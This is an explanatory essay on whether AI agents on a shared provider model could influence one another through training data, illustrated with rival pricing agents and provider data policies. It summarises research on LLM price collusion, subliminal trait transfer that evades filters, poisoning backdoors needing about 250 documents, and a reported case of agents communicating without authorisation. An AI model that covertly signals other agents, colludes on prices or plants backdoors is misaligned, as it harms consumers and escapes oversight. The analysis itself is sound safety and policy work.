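# Why outsiders cannot rule out communication between AI agents through a provider's training data

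## What a training-mediated channel is and what ruling it out requires

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps, reading inputs, writing text and calling other software. Many firms that run agents have never trained a model and instead pay a provider, a company that trains a model and serves it over the internet, so agents with different owners often run on the same model. Providers may use text that passes through their services to train later models. If that text includes one agent's outputs, and a second agent later runs on the resulting model, the first agent can influence the second without sending it any message. This path is called a training-mediated channel.

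Suppose two rival firms, A and B, sell similar coffee machines, and each uses a pricing agent that runs on the same provider's model. Every morning A's agent reads recent sales and B's posted prices, writes out some reasoning, and sets a price. One day it writes that going below 80 euros only starts a price war and that holding at 95 is more profitable. Nobody at A shows this reasoning to anyone at B. Some months later B's agent, by then running on a newer model, starts avoiding prices below 90 euros. The question is whether the reasoning A's agent wrote contributed to that change.

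In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent running on GPT-4 and let the firms compete for 300 periods. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could affect each other only through the prices they set. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and an August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2. In a footnote, the economists add that the agents' queries were not used to train the models, which rules out training as "an indirect communication channel" between the agents. They leave open whether anyone should worry about such a channel.

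### The path, link by link

For A's sentence about price wars to reach B through the provider's logs, seven things have to happen.

1. A's agent writes the sentence, in its answer or in the notes it keeps for itself.
2. The provider logs it. Prompts, uploaded files, outputs, tool calls and feedback together make up the provider's deployment data.
3. The provider retains the log long enough to use it.
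4. A person or a filter selects the sentence, or something derived from it, for training.
5. The provider trains a model on it.
6. The provider deploys that model.
7. B's agent runs on it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. This includes fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained on ratings. A's sentence could enter at any of these points. It might serve as an example to imitate. Or training might use only the thumbs-up from A's sales analyst, which goes into the reward model and leads it to score cautious pricing a little higher. Either way, the result is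 a new set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its inputs.

On the serving side, B's agent sends requests to an endpoint, the named address from which a model responds. The name in the request determines which model responds. A snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is a dated version that the provider says will stay fixed. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias gpt-5.6 routes to gpt-5.6-sol, and OpenAI changed the model behind another alias, chat-latest, four times between late June and late November 2026.

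An agent that calls an alias can therefore switch overnight to weights trained on A's data, without B doing anything. An agent that calls a snapshot stays on the old weights, but only for as long as the provider serves them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless there are safety or compliance reasons to move faster, and sets the shutdown of gpt-5-2025-08-07 for 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. B may also use a fine-tune, a version of the provider's model trained further on B's own data. This doesn't rule out the channel, because a fine-tune starts from the base model's weights, which already include any effect of A's text.

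A message need not take long to pass through training data to a later model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks apart, though outsiders can't tell from release dates how recent the training data were. The delay could be even shorter with continual learning, where a provider keeps updating a model's weights as new data arrive.

### What would close the channel

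Write X for A's outputs, D for the training set, W for the new weights and Y for the behaviour of B's agent. The training path is a chain:

$$X \rightarrow D \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$$

Each arrow means that a step depends only on the one before it. The training run sees A's text only as it appears in D, and D affects B's agent only through W. We also assume for now that A and B have nothing else in common.

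The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. For a chain like this one, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies: no processing step can add information about the source that the step before it had already lost. It follows that

$$I(X;Y) \le \min\{\,I(X;D),\; I(D;W),\; I(W;Y)\,\}$$

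The channel can carry no more information than its narrowest link. If nothing from A enters D, then I(X;D) is zero and so is I(X;Y), however thoroughly the model memorises its training data. Ruling out the channel therefore requires proving only that one link carries no information.

A narrow link can still carry a message. Suppose the only trace of A in the training set is a yes-or-no rating on each of 1,000 answers. The channel then carries at most 1,000 bits, but a choice between pricing high and pricing low takes only one. De-identification, which removes names, account links and similar details, also narrows the link without cutting it, since the sentence about price wars never had a name in it.

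The inequality applies only if D contains everything through which A's text could shape the weights, including ratings and any summaries or rewrites that another model made from the logs. A cut also has to be made at a point that every route passes through. Suppose A opts out of training and B does not. A's text can still enter D in two ways. If B's agent reads A's posted prices each morning, those prices enter the logs as part of B's prompts. (In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each agent's prompt listed all firms' prices for the last 100 periods.) A's agent might also write a product page that a web crawler collects for pretraining, which involves no customer log.

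Fish and colleagues mention that their queries were excluded from training, but they also had a second safeguard. Their main runs, in December 2023 and January 2024, used the 0613 snapshot of GPT-4, which already existed when the runs began. If the snapshot stayed fixed, nothing the agents wrote could have affected the weights they were running on. I think this is about as clean as an outside experiment gets, but outsiders still can't verify that the provider kept the queries out of training or left the snapshot unchanged.

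### Why similar behaviour proves nothing

Similar reasoning at the two ends of a possible channel is weak evidence that the channel exists. If B's agent begins to reason about price wars in nearly the words that A's agent used, the shared weights could explain the match. Both agents ran on the same weights before either wrote anything, and the same weights tend to produce the same reasoning.

Separate runs of the same model can make correlated errors without any contact with one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors of such runs on forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

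A small model by two researchers at the University of Toronto makes the problem exact. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, consider two sellers who take price recommendations from one LLM. In any round the LLM is in a high-price mode with probability θ and otherwise in a low-price mode. Each seller separately gets the recommendation that matches the mode with probability ρ. Both therefore receive "high" with probability

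$$\theta\rho^2 + (1-\theta)(1-\rho)^2$$

When θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85, the two recommendations agree 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for independent coin tosses, and one seller's recommendation carries about 0.18 bits of information about the other's. This happens even though no data has moved between the sellers and nobody has retrained anything. Once the mode is known, one recommendation gives no further information about the other.

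In the coffee-machine case the old weights, call them W₀, have the role of that mode. They produced A's text, and they may also be the starting point for the new weights, so they feed into both ends of the chain and the simple inequality no longer applies as it stands. Demand, costs and news act on both agents too; call these E. The test has to hold all of this fixed:

$$I(X;Y \mid W_0,E) \le \min\{\,I(X;D \mid W_0,E),\; I(D;W \mid W_0,E),\; I(W;Y \mid W_0,E)\,\}$$

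The question is whether B's behaviour still carries any information about what A's agent wrote, given the old model and the shared circumstances. B can partly answer this by querying the old snapshot alongside the new one while the provider still serves both. But the difference between them reflects everything the provider changed, and A's text is at most a small part of that.

Using another provider's model as the control doesn't settle the question either, because models with different owners can still closely resemble each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, and suggests overlapping public training data as one cause. These figures are not comparable with the 0.68 above, which comes from right-or-wrong scores on other questions. Showing that agents with matching set-ups price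 higher than mismatched ones wouldn't help either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pattern for pairs of LLM pricing agents and attributes it to how they play against each other, although a difference in model size alone did little to lower prices.

Some routes from A to B bypass training altogether, so conditioning on the old model does not control for them. B's agent sees A's prices in the market and may read A's website while it works. The two agents may also share a cache or memory store that nobody thinks of as shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents with a store that nobody had described to them as shared. Among simulated worlds where a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, a read across agents followed in 213 of 215 in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other. Someone who saw only the agents'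 final answers could easily attribute the resulting coordination to training.

Randomisation controls for the common cause without access to W₀. A can draw a product code at random and have its agent include it. The code doesn't depend on the old weights or the coffee market, so if B's agent later produces it and could not have read it anywhere, training is the likely explanation. A null result is much less informative because it covers only one code, repeated a particular number of times, and one later model. A model can also learn from A's logs to avoid price wars without being able to reproduce any string in them.

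### Influence without intent

A training-mediated channel can be intentional or unintentional. A's agent might deliberately fill its outputs with warnings against undercutting, hoping that a later model absorbs them, or it might just do its job while the logs accumulate. Either case counts if B's behaviour changes as a result. The influence also need not be readable in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's number sequences sometimes takes on that model's quirks.

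The second half of Cao and Hu's model shows how the accidental kind could work. After every batch of b rounds, the provider retrains on both sellers' prices and profits. θ goes up if high-price recommendations earned more than low-price ones, and down if they earned less. The model assumes that all the links are open, and neither seller is trying to communicate with the other.

What happens next depends on how reliably the recommendations follow the mode. When one seller goes high and the other low, the low-price seller takes the market, so frequent mismatches teach the model to recommend low prices. When the sellers nearly always match, joint high prices pay, and retraining can reinforce them. The dividing line is

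$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

where r, between 1 and 2, is the relative profitability of the high price. With r at 1.5 the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, retraining always leads back to low prices. Above it there are two stable outcomes, one competitive and one with mostly high prices, and the starting value of θ matters. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, with ρ at 0.85 and θ starting at 0.5. The high-price outcome won in 15% of runs when the provider retrained after every round and in all of them when it retrained after every 64, because larger batches average out the noise that might have tipped the model back towards competition.

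This is theory, and it assumes that sellers adopt the advice and that the provider can observe or infer what they earned. In the June 2026 revision, titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that anything that weakens the link between the model's tendency and the sellers' actual prices pushes the market back towards competition, including a second provider, noisier recommendations, or sellers who ignore them.

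The model also shows that high prices do not prove a channel exists. The two sellers are symmetric, so A's records and B's records push θ in the same direction on average. Deleting all of A's records from the batch would make the drift noisier but would not change its expected value. B's records would still reflect A's prices, because B's profits depend on what A charged.

### Possible, in use, ruled out

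Three claims about A and B can be confused. The first is that the channel is possible, meaning that no link is known to be cut and that models can learn this sort of thing from this sort of data. Laboratory work and a permissive data policy can establish this. The second is that the channel is in use, meaning that A's outputs changed what B's agent does. Open links don't show this, because the inequality gives only an upper limit; A's sentence may be in the training set without affecting B's prices. The third is that somebody has ruled the channel out, meaning that every route through training is cut for everything A's agent wrote, not just for the strings somebody thought to test.

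A failed search for influence makes the second claim less likely. It does not get anyone to the third.

A provider may find it easier to rule the channel out than to show that it was used. Showing use would require tracing a model's behaviour to particular training documents, which, as Fish and colleagues note, is an open problem in computer science even with access to the training set. To rule the channel out, the provider would instead have to show from its own records that D contains nothing derived from A's outputs, or that B's agent always ran on weights that predate those outputs.

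## What later models can pick up from earlier outputs

If nothing blocked the path from A's logs to B's agent, how much could pass would depend on what a model learns from training on another model's text. A model trained on many warnings against price wars will probably write more such warnings. But models can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, which is harder for a provider to notice and remove.

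### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues posted the first experiments on this effect, subliminal learning, as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published them in April 2026. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love a particular animal or tree and had it write only numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model, a second copy of GPT-4.1, on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

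OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that this work used, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. For their replication, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, turned to models that anyone can download. Their procedure went like this:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, for example, pandas and thinks about them all the time.
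2. The teacher gets a short list of numbers and writes up to ten more. It does this 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards anything that isn't a correctly formatted list, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A student with the same original weights as the teacher trains on those 10,000 lists and never sees the system prompt.
5. A control student trains on 10,000 lists from a model without the prompt. Both students then answer neutral questions about their favourites.

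The effect varied by model and trait. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Yet Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that loved those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. In the animal experiments, the training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers that properly named a favourite from about 99% to about 50%.

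A's pricing agent resembles the teacher in this set-up. It is the provider's model, writing prices under a system prompt that gives it an aim, perhaps to protect margins. If the provider discarded the agent's reasoning and trained the next model only on the prices, that model might still pick up some of the aim. The comparison is limited because, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, the laboratory prompts were heavy-handed and a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

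More complicated traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on unrelated data from a teacher that had learned to count letters. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, still below the teacher's. The paper also reports the transfer of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### Why a shared model line is the favourable case

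Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass from teacher to student mainly when the two are the same model. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* compares a neural network to pushpins joined by string. Pulling one of the student's strings towards its position in the teacher drags the neighbouring pins along, but this moves those pins closer to their positions in the teacher only if the two networks started out in much the same arrangement.

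The theoretical result behind this picture is that, under certain conditions, a student that learns to imitate a teacher's outputs also moves towards the teacher in other respects, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, represent the teacher's trait as a single vector Δ_T added to the model's internal activations. The student learns a vector of its own, which starts at zero. With enough data and a small trait, the student's first training step points in the direction FΔ_T, where F is a matrix measuring how strongly each possible change affects the numbers the model writes. F has no negative eigenvalues, so

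$$\Delta_T \cdot F\Delta_T \ge 0$$

Learning to write the teacher's numbers therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's trait, unless the trait has no effect on the numbers. Even then, it doesn't push the student away from the trait.

The same vector would represent something else in a different model, so the guarantee would no longer hold. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait similarly and finds that a vector taken from one model explained that model's outputs more reliably than it explained another model's outputs.

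In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student have to share. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters. The versions differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

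| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point isn't necessary, then, but it makes a very large difference. In the last row, most gains were tiny, although one student gained 61 points.

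This matters for A and B because their provider may build a new model by continuing to train the weights that A's agent ran on, which puts it close to the top row, or by pretraining from scratch, perhaps at a different size, which puts it nearer the bottom. B can't tell from a product name or version number which of these happened.

### What filtering can miss

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspects that Cloud and colleagues failed to remove everything related to the teacher's traits. They acknowledge this possibility in their paper, but Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they go with.

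Later work supports Hickok for one kind of data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a variant called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. A rule-based filter removes answers that refer to the teacher's favourite, and an LLM judge that knows the favourite looks for subtler signs. Models trained on the filtered answers still pick up the preference, even when they come from a different family than the teacher. Follow-up studies found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and LLM judges could often spot.

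Her explanation fits plain numbers less well. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The 10,000 lists taken together could still differ. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with an independent random draw, preserving only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with only 5–36% in four larger models called OLMo.

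For A and B, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Either way, the filter let the trait through.

A provider could screen its data more effectively than with a word search. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that looks for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. The prompt it found named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from animal-loving teacher models. The method also identified the animal for datasets that had failed to change the student model. It requires the data and the model's weights, and B has neither.

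Filtering A's text would also not help if the influence came through a score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own outputs, which an LLM judge with a hidden trait had scored. The student picked up the trait in 17 of 48 conditions, and transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges. A's preferences could reach a later model this way only if they first influenced the judge.

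### How few documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small amount of text, such as one customer's, can affect a model even when the training set is large, if somebody writes the text to have an effect. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

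The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

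At one document a day, A's agent would write 250 in a little over eight months. But its ordinary logs would look nothing like the 250 documents described above, which all linked one trigger to one strange behaviour that the rest of the training text did little to counteract. A's remarks about price wars vary from day to day, and everything else the model learns about pricing can weaken their effect.

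The experiment also favored the attacker because the researchers put the documents directly into the training set, bypassing any filter, and tested models that are small by current standards. In a related experiment, where a trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A backdoor also does nothing until its trigger appears in the input, so B's agent would have to encounter the trigger.

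The figure of 250 is therefore a reason to take deliberate signalling by A seriously, but it isn't an estimate of the amount of everyday traffic needed to change a later model's prices.

### The case that the channel is too weak to matter

One reason for scepticism is that the laboratory effect is fragile. Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small adapter and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its changes can take. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.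 B's agent would run under B's system prompt rather than A's, so any transfer might be weaker.

The claim about adapters has not held up well. Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison used the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. With 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 lists, the student whose weights could all change also acquired a strong preference.

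Hu and colleagues also produced transfer in Llama models that had shown very little, just by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing. So failing to find transfer under one training recipe is weak evidence that it won't occur under another, and outsiders don't know which recipe a provider uses.

Despite these results, a sceptic can still make a strong argument about how much data this would take. In the work by Chen and colleagues, a student that saw the teacher's full probabilities for every next token recovered the trait vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher had picked, which are what an ordinary log records, was still well short of that with tens of thousands. Each picked token is a noisy sample, and training gradually amplifies the noise along with the trait. More independent examples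 reduce the noise, but repeating the same ones doesn't.

A's agent makes one pricing decision each morning, so it would need about 27 years to write 10,000 of them. If 1,000 shops used the same pricing agent with the same system prompt, together they would write that many in ten days. The number of outputs needed is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that one firm could send a message than to doubt that a widely used product could influence later models. New prompts aren't essential either, since Chen and colleagues found that fresh answers to a fixed set of prompts worked as well as adding new prompts.

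Dilution is another objection. In the standard experiments, the student trains only on the teacher's lists. When Hu and colleagues replaced more and more of those lists with unrelated numbers, the student's preference for the animal weakened. A's logs would be a tiny share of a training set with billions of examples, and the provider would probably remove duplicates and low-quality text first. The poisoning result doesn't answer this objection, because dilution may affect a rare trigger and a general attitude to pricing differently.

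Delay limits the channel further. If A's remark about holding at 95 euros reaches B's agent months later, the price of coffee machines may have changed, and a reply would have to wait for another training run. Two agents could hardly negotiate this way, though a general reluctance to undercut rivals would stay relevant much longer than a specific price.

Nobody has publicly documented two customers' agents communicating through a provider's training data. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run, but those agents communicated directly through shared infrastructure rather than through training data. The lack of documented cases should only slightly lower estimates of how common or strong the effect is, because accidental influence leaves no message to find, and the logs and training sets that might reveal it belong to the providers.

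The sceptic's simplest argument applies regardless of how models learn. Large providers say that, by default, they don't train on business customers' traffic. A is a business, so if that holds for its account, none of its logs reach the training set.

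## What providers promise about conversations and API traffic

Whether a provider may train on A's sentence about price wars depends largely on the account it was sent through. Suppose A's agent uses OpenAI's API, which lets software call a model directly. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. But if A's sales analyst pastes the agent's reasoning into her personal ChatGPT account to get a second opinion, OpenAI may train on that conversation unless she has turned off training in her settings.

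### What happens by default

Most consumer services train on conversations by default, while most business services do not. The consumer default covers some agents as well as chatbots. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as services for individuals whose content it may train on. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), a legal analysis of what providers could learn from their business customers, says that every major provider has promised not to train on enterprise data.

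The table shows the defaults in the second half of 2026. The OpenAI entries and the one for Anthropic's business services rely mainly on the companies' own pages. The others rely on Engadget's September guide, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, and, for Meta's Muse, a September article by Scripps News.

| Service | Trains by default | How to change it | Retention and exceptions |
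|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, individual plans | Yes | Opt out in settings or the privacy portal | OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, except de-identified copies and chats it keeps for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API and business plans | No | An organisation can opt in | For the API, abuse-monitoring logs usually last up to 30 days; some stored data stays until the customer deletes it |
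| Claude, individual plans | Yes | Opt out under Privacy | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Claude API and business plans | No | An organisation can opt in | At least 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Google Gemini | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | Up to three years for chats that a human reviewer has read |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, except voice | Opt out under Privacy | Microsoft may still use chats for advertising and general product improvement |
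| xAI's Grok | Yes | Opt out in X's privacy settings | The default also covers public posts on X |
| Meta AI | Yes | None for US users; an objection form in the UK and EU | Meta also uses the chats to target advertising |
| Meta's Muse | Yes | Turn off "Help improve our AI" | The change also applies to earlier interactions |

The two guides are probably both right about Meta, though they seem to disagree. Engadget reports that US users have no way to opt out, while Scripps News describes a switch and quotes Meta's assurance that, with the switch off, the company won't use interactions with Muse to develop its AI. Engadget is mainly describing Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, whereas the switch belongs to Muse, a newer agent. A US customer who uses both would therefore be able to opt out only for Muse.

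For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University coded 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI against questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. The documents often left out essential information about what the companies did with the data. King and colleagues examined only the policies, so their findings concern what the companies permit themselves to do. A company might train on more or less data than its policy allows.

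Providers also change their defaults. Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it rewrote its terms and gave users until 28 September to accept or decline. For users who left training on, it extended retention from 30 days to up to five years. Google used to have a single setting for chat history and training, and kept each conversation for 72 hours when it was off. In November 2026 Google separated the two, and it now keeps chats for longer when history is off.

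To know whether a provider could have trained on A's sentence, B would therefore need the policy that applied when A wrote it and every change to that policy while the provider kept the log.

### How a closed setting reopens

An opt-out usually covers only new conversations. OpenAI's page on model improvement (March 2026 edition) promises that the company won't train on new conversations after a user opts out, which leaves old ones available for training. Opting out also doesn't remove anything from models that have already trained on the user's chats. Deleting old chats helps only partly, because OpenAI may keep chats that it has de-identified and separated from the account. In its Korean privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) also reserves the right to use de-identified personal data to improve its services. De-identified user data does go into training, and according to Scripps News, it was the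 source of the 53 images that OpenAI's agents leaked this year.

Feedback is another exception. If A's analyst clicks a thumbs-up under one of the agent's answers, the provider may be able to use that rating more freely than the answer itself. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use business customers' feedback "without restriction or compensation". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also let the company use feedback without any obligation to the customer. Neither contract makes clear whether feedback includes the rated answer as well as the rating. But even a rating alone can convey a preference for high or low prices.

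Consumer services have similar exceptions. Scripps News reports that Google may train on Gemini chats if the user submits feedback, even with activity turned off. *Anthropic API Terms*, a summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, indicates that Anthropic may train on feedback and on chats flagged for safety review even after a consumer opts out. A language model wrote the summary, so it is weaker evidence than the terms themselves.

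A business can also choose to share its data. OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or complete inputs and outputs, for one project or the whole organisation. It uses this data to inform later evaluation and training. Anthropic offers a comparable opt-in, called Development Partner Mode, under its *Service Specific Terms*. Nobody at B can see whether A has turned on such a setting.

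A itself might not know whether its logs are shared. Many shops would buy a pricing agent from a software vendor instead of building one, and the vendor would hold the API account and decide whether to share the logs. An administrator at the vendor could make every shop's logs available for training by changing one setting.

What a provider promises can also depend on whether the customer pays. As of 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API allowed it to use prompts and answers from the free tier, but not the paid tier, to improve its products. If A's developers tested the agent on a free key before launch, the promise to paying customers wouldn't have covered those tests.

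### What the business contracts cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both make promises about "Customer Content", which they define as inputs and outputs. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to use this content to "develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly agrees". Anthropic makes the narrower promise that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services".

The wording has varied. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) had no exception for customers who agree. In an edition for government buyers, sold through the reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI also promises not to train any models on the content, except in work done solely for the customer, and not to use it for commercial advantage without the customer's consent. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, so B might find the standard contract online but never learn which version A signed.

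Dinneen and Vagle argue that these definitions leave gaps. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". They suggest that a summary of A's logs might not count as a response if a system writes it for the provider's own use and A never sees it, and they point out that Anthropic has published a method for sorting de-identified conversations into clusters by type of use. The same doubt could apply to an agent's hidden reasoning, the working text that some models produce before they answer and that customers may see only in part. A's agent could well use that text to explain why it shouldn't start a price war.

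OpenAI's technical documentation gives their argument some support. In *Your data*, OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "metadata derived from that customer content", such as classifier outputs. Another category, system data, includes analytics and usage statistics that contain no customer content. A record that A's agent had declined to undercut a rival 40 times in a month might fall into one of these categories. It would contain the information that matters to B without including anything the agent wrote.

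Dinneen and Vagle also ask which uses the promises rule out. Training a new version of the model on A's outputs clearly breaks both. They are less sure about using the outputs to build a test set, adjust a system prompt, decide which model should handle a request, or train a separate classifier. A ban on training models doesn't obviously cover a test set, but a test set can influence the model B receives, because the provider may use the scores to choose which candidate to release.

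For inputs and outputs themselves, the gap is smaller than this suggests. Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list the permitted uses and forbid everything else. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does this in the sentence just before the one they quote. Under that sentence, OpenAI may use Customer Content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Building a general test set from A's prices would be hard to fit under any of these purposes.

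Both companies' confidentiality clauses also cover Customer Content, which the companies may use only to exercise their rights and perform their obligations under the contract. For Anthropic's customers, this partly makes up for the narrowness of "train models", since tuning a routing system for everyone else's benefit isn't an obligation to A.

The promises are weakest on derived data and on the permission to use content to prevent abuse. A provider could argue that training a safety classifier on A's logs prevents abuse. If it later used that classifier to select training data or score a new model's answers, A's text could shape the new model without appearing in its training set. Training the classifier would be harder to justify under Anthropic's wording, because a classifier is itself a model. Neither company has said publicly that it does this with business customers' content, and Dinneen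 and Vagle acknowledge that outsiders don't know whether, or how much, providers exploit such gaps.

The companies can also change the terms. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them and don't apply retroactively. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that it judges will materially affect the customer, though it can give less when the law requires the change. Other changes apply as soon as OpenAI posts them. A customer with a signed order form has more protection, because most later updates don't apply to that order. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, override the main agreement wherever the two conflict, so someone who reads only the main agreement could miss an exception.

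### Zero data retention

A provider that promises not to train on a customer's data still keeps logs on its servers. Under zero data retention, the provider also agrees not to store the customer's prompts and outputs after it has answered. This removes retention, the third link in the chain from A to B. Providers currently collect data first and train on it later, so they can't train on text they have actually discarded.

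OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero data retention, and some API features don't support it. The Agents endpoint, for example, stores the state of a task until the customer deletes it, and the Files and Batches endpoints also keep data. If A built its pricing agent with these features, some of the agent's work could remain on OpenAI's systems even with zero data retention switched on.

By contrast, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers use what it calls Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Dinneen and Vagle reported in August 2026 that customers with zero data retention couldn't use one of these models, Claude Fable 5, under a restriction Anthropic had introduced on 9 June. The clause that allows Anthropic to keep the data overrides any earlier promise of zero retention, and an earlier edition of its service-specific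 terms did not include it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company retains the data because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, someone trying to get past a model's safeguards might send hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, each of which looks harmless alone. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

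The restriction on Fable 5 still holds by default but no longer applies to everyone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. *Covered Models* extends the offer to Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. The offer is temporary and covers customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* confirms that other customers must still accept 30-day retention to use these models.

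OpenAI has tried to make monitoring compatible with zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without seeing the prompts or answers behind it. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. But OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with advance written notice.

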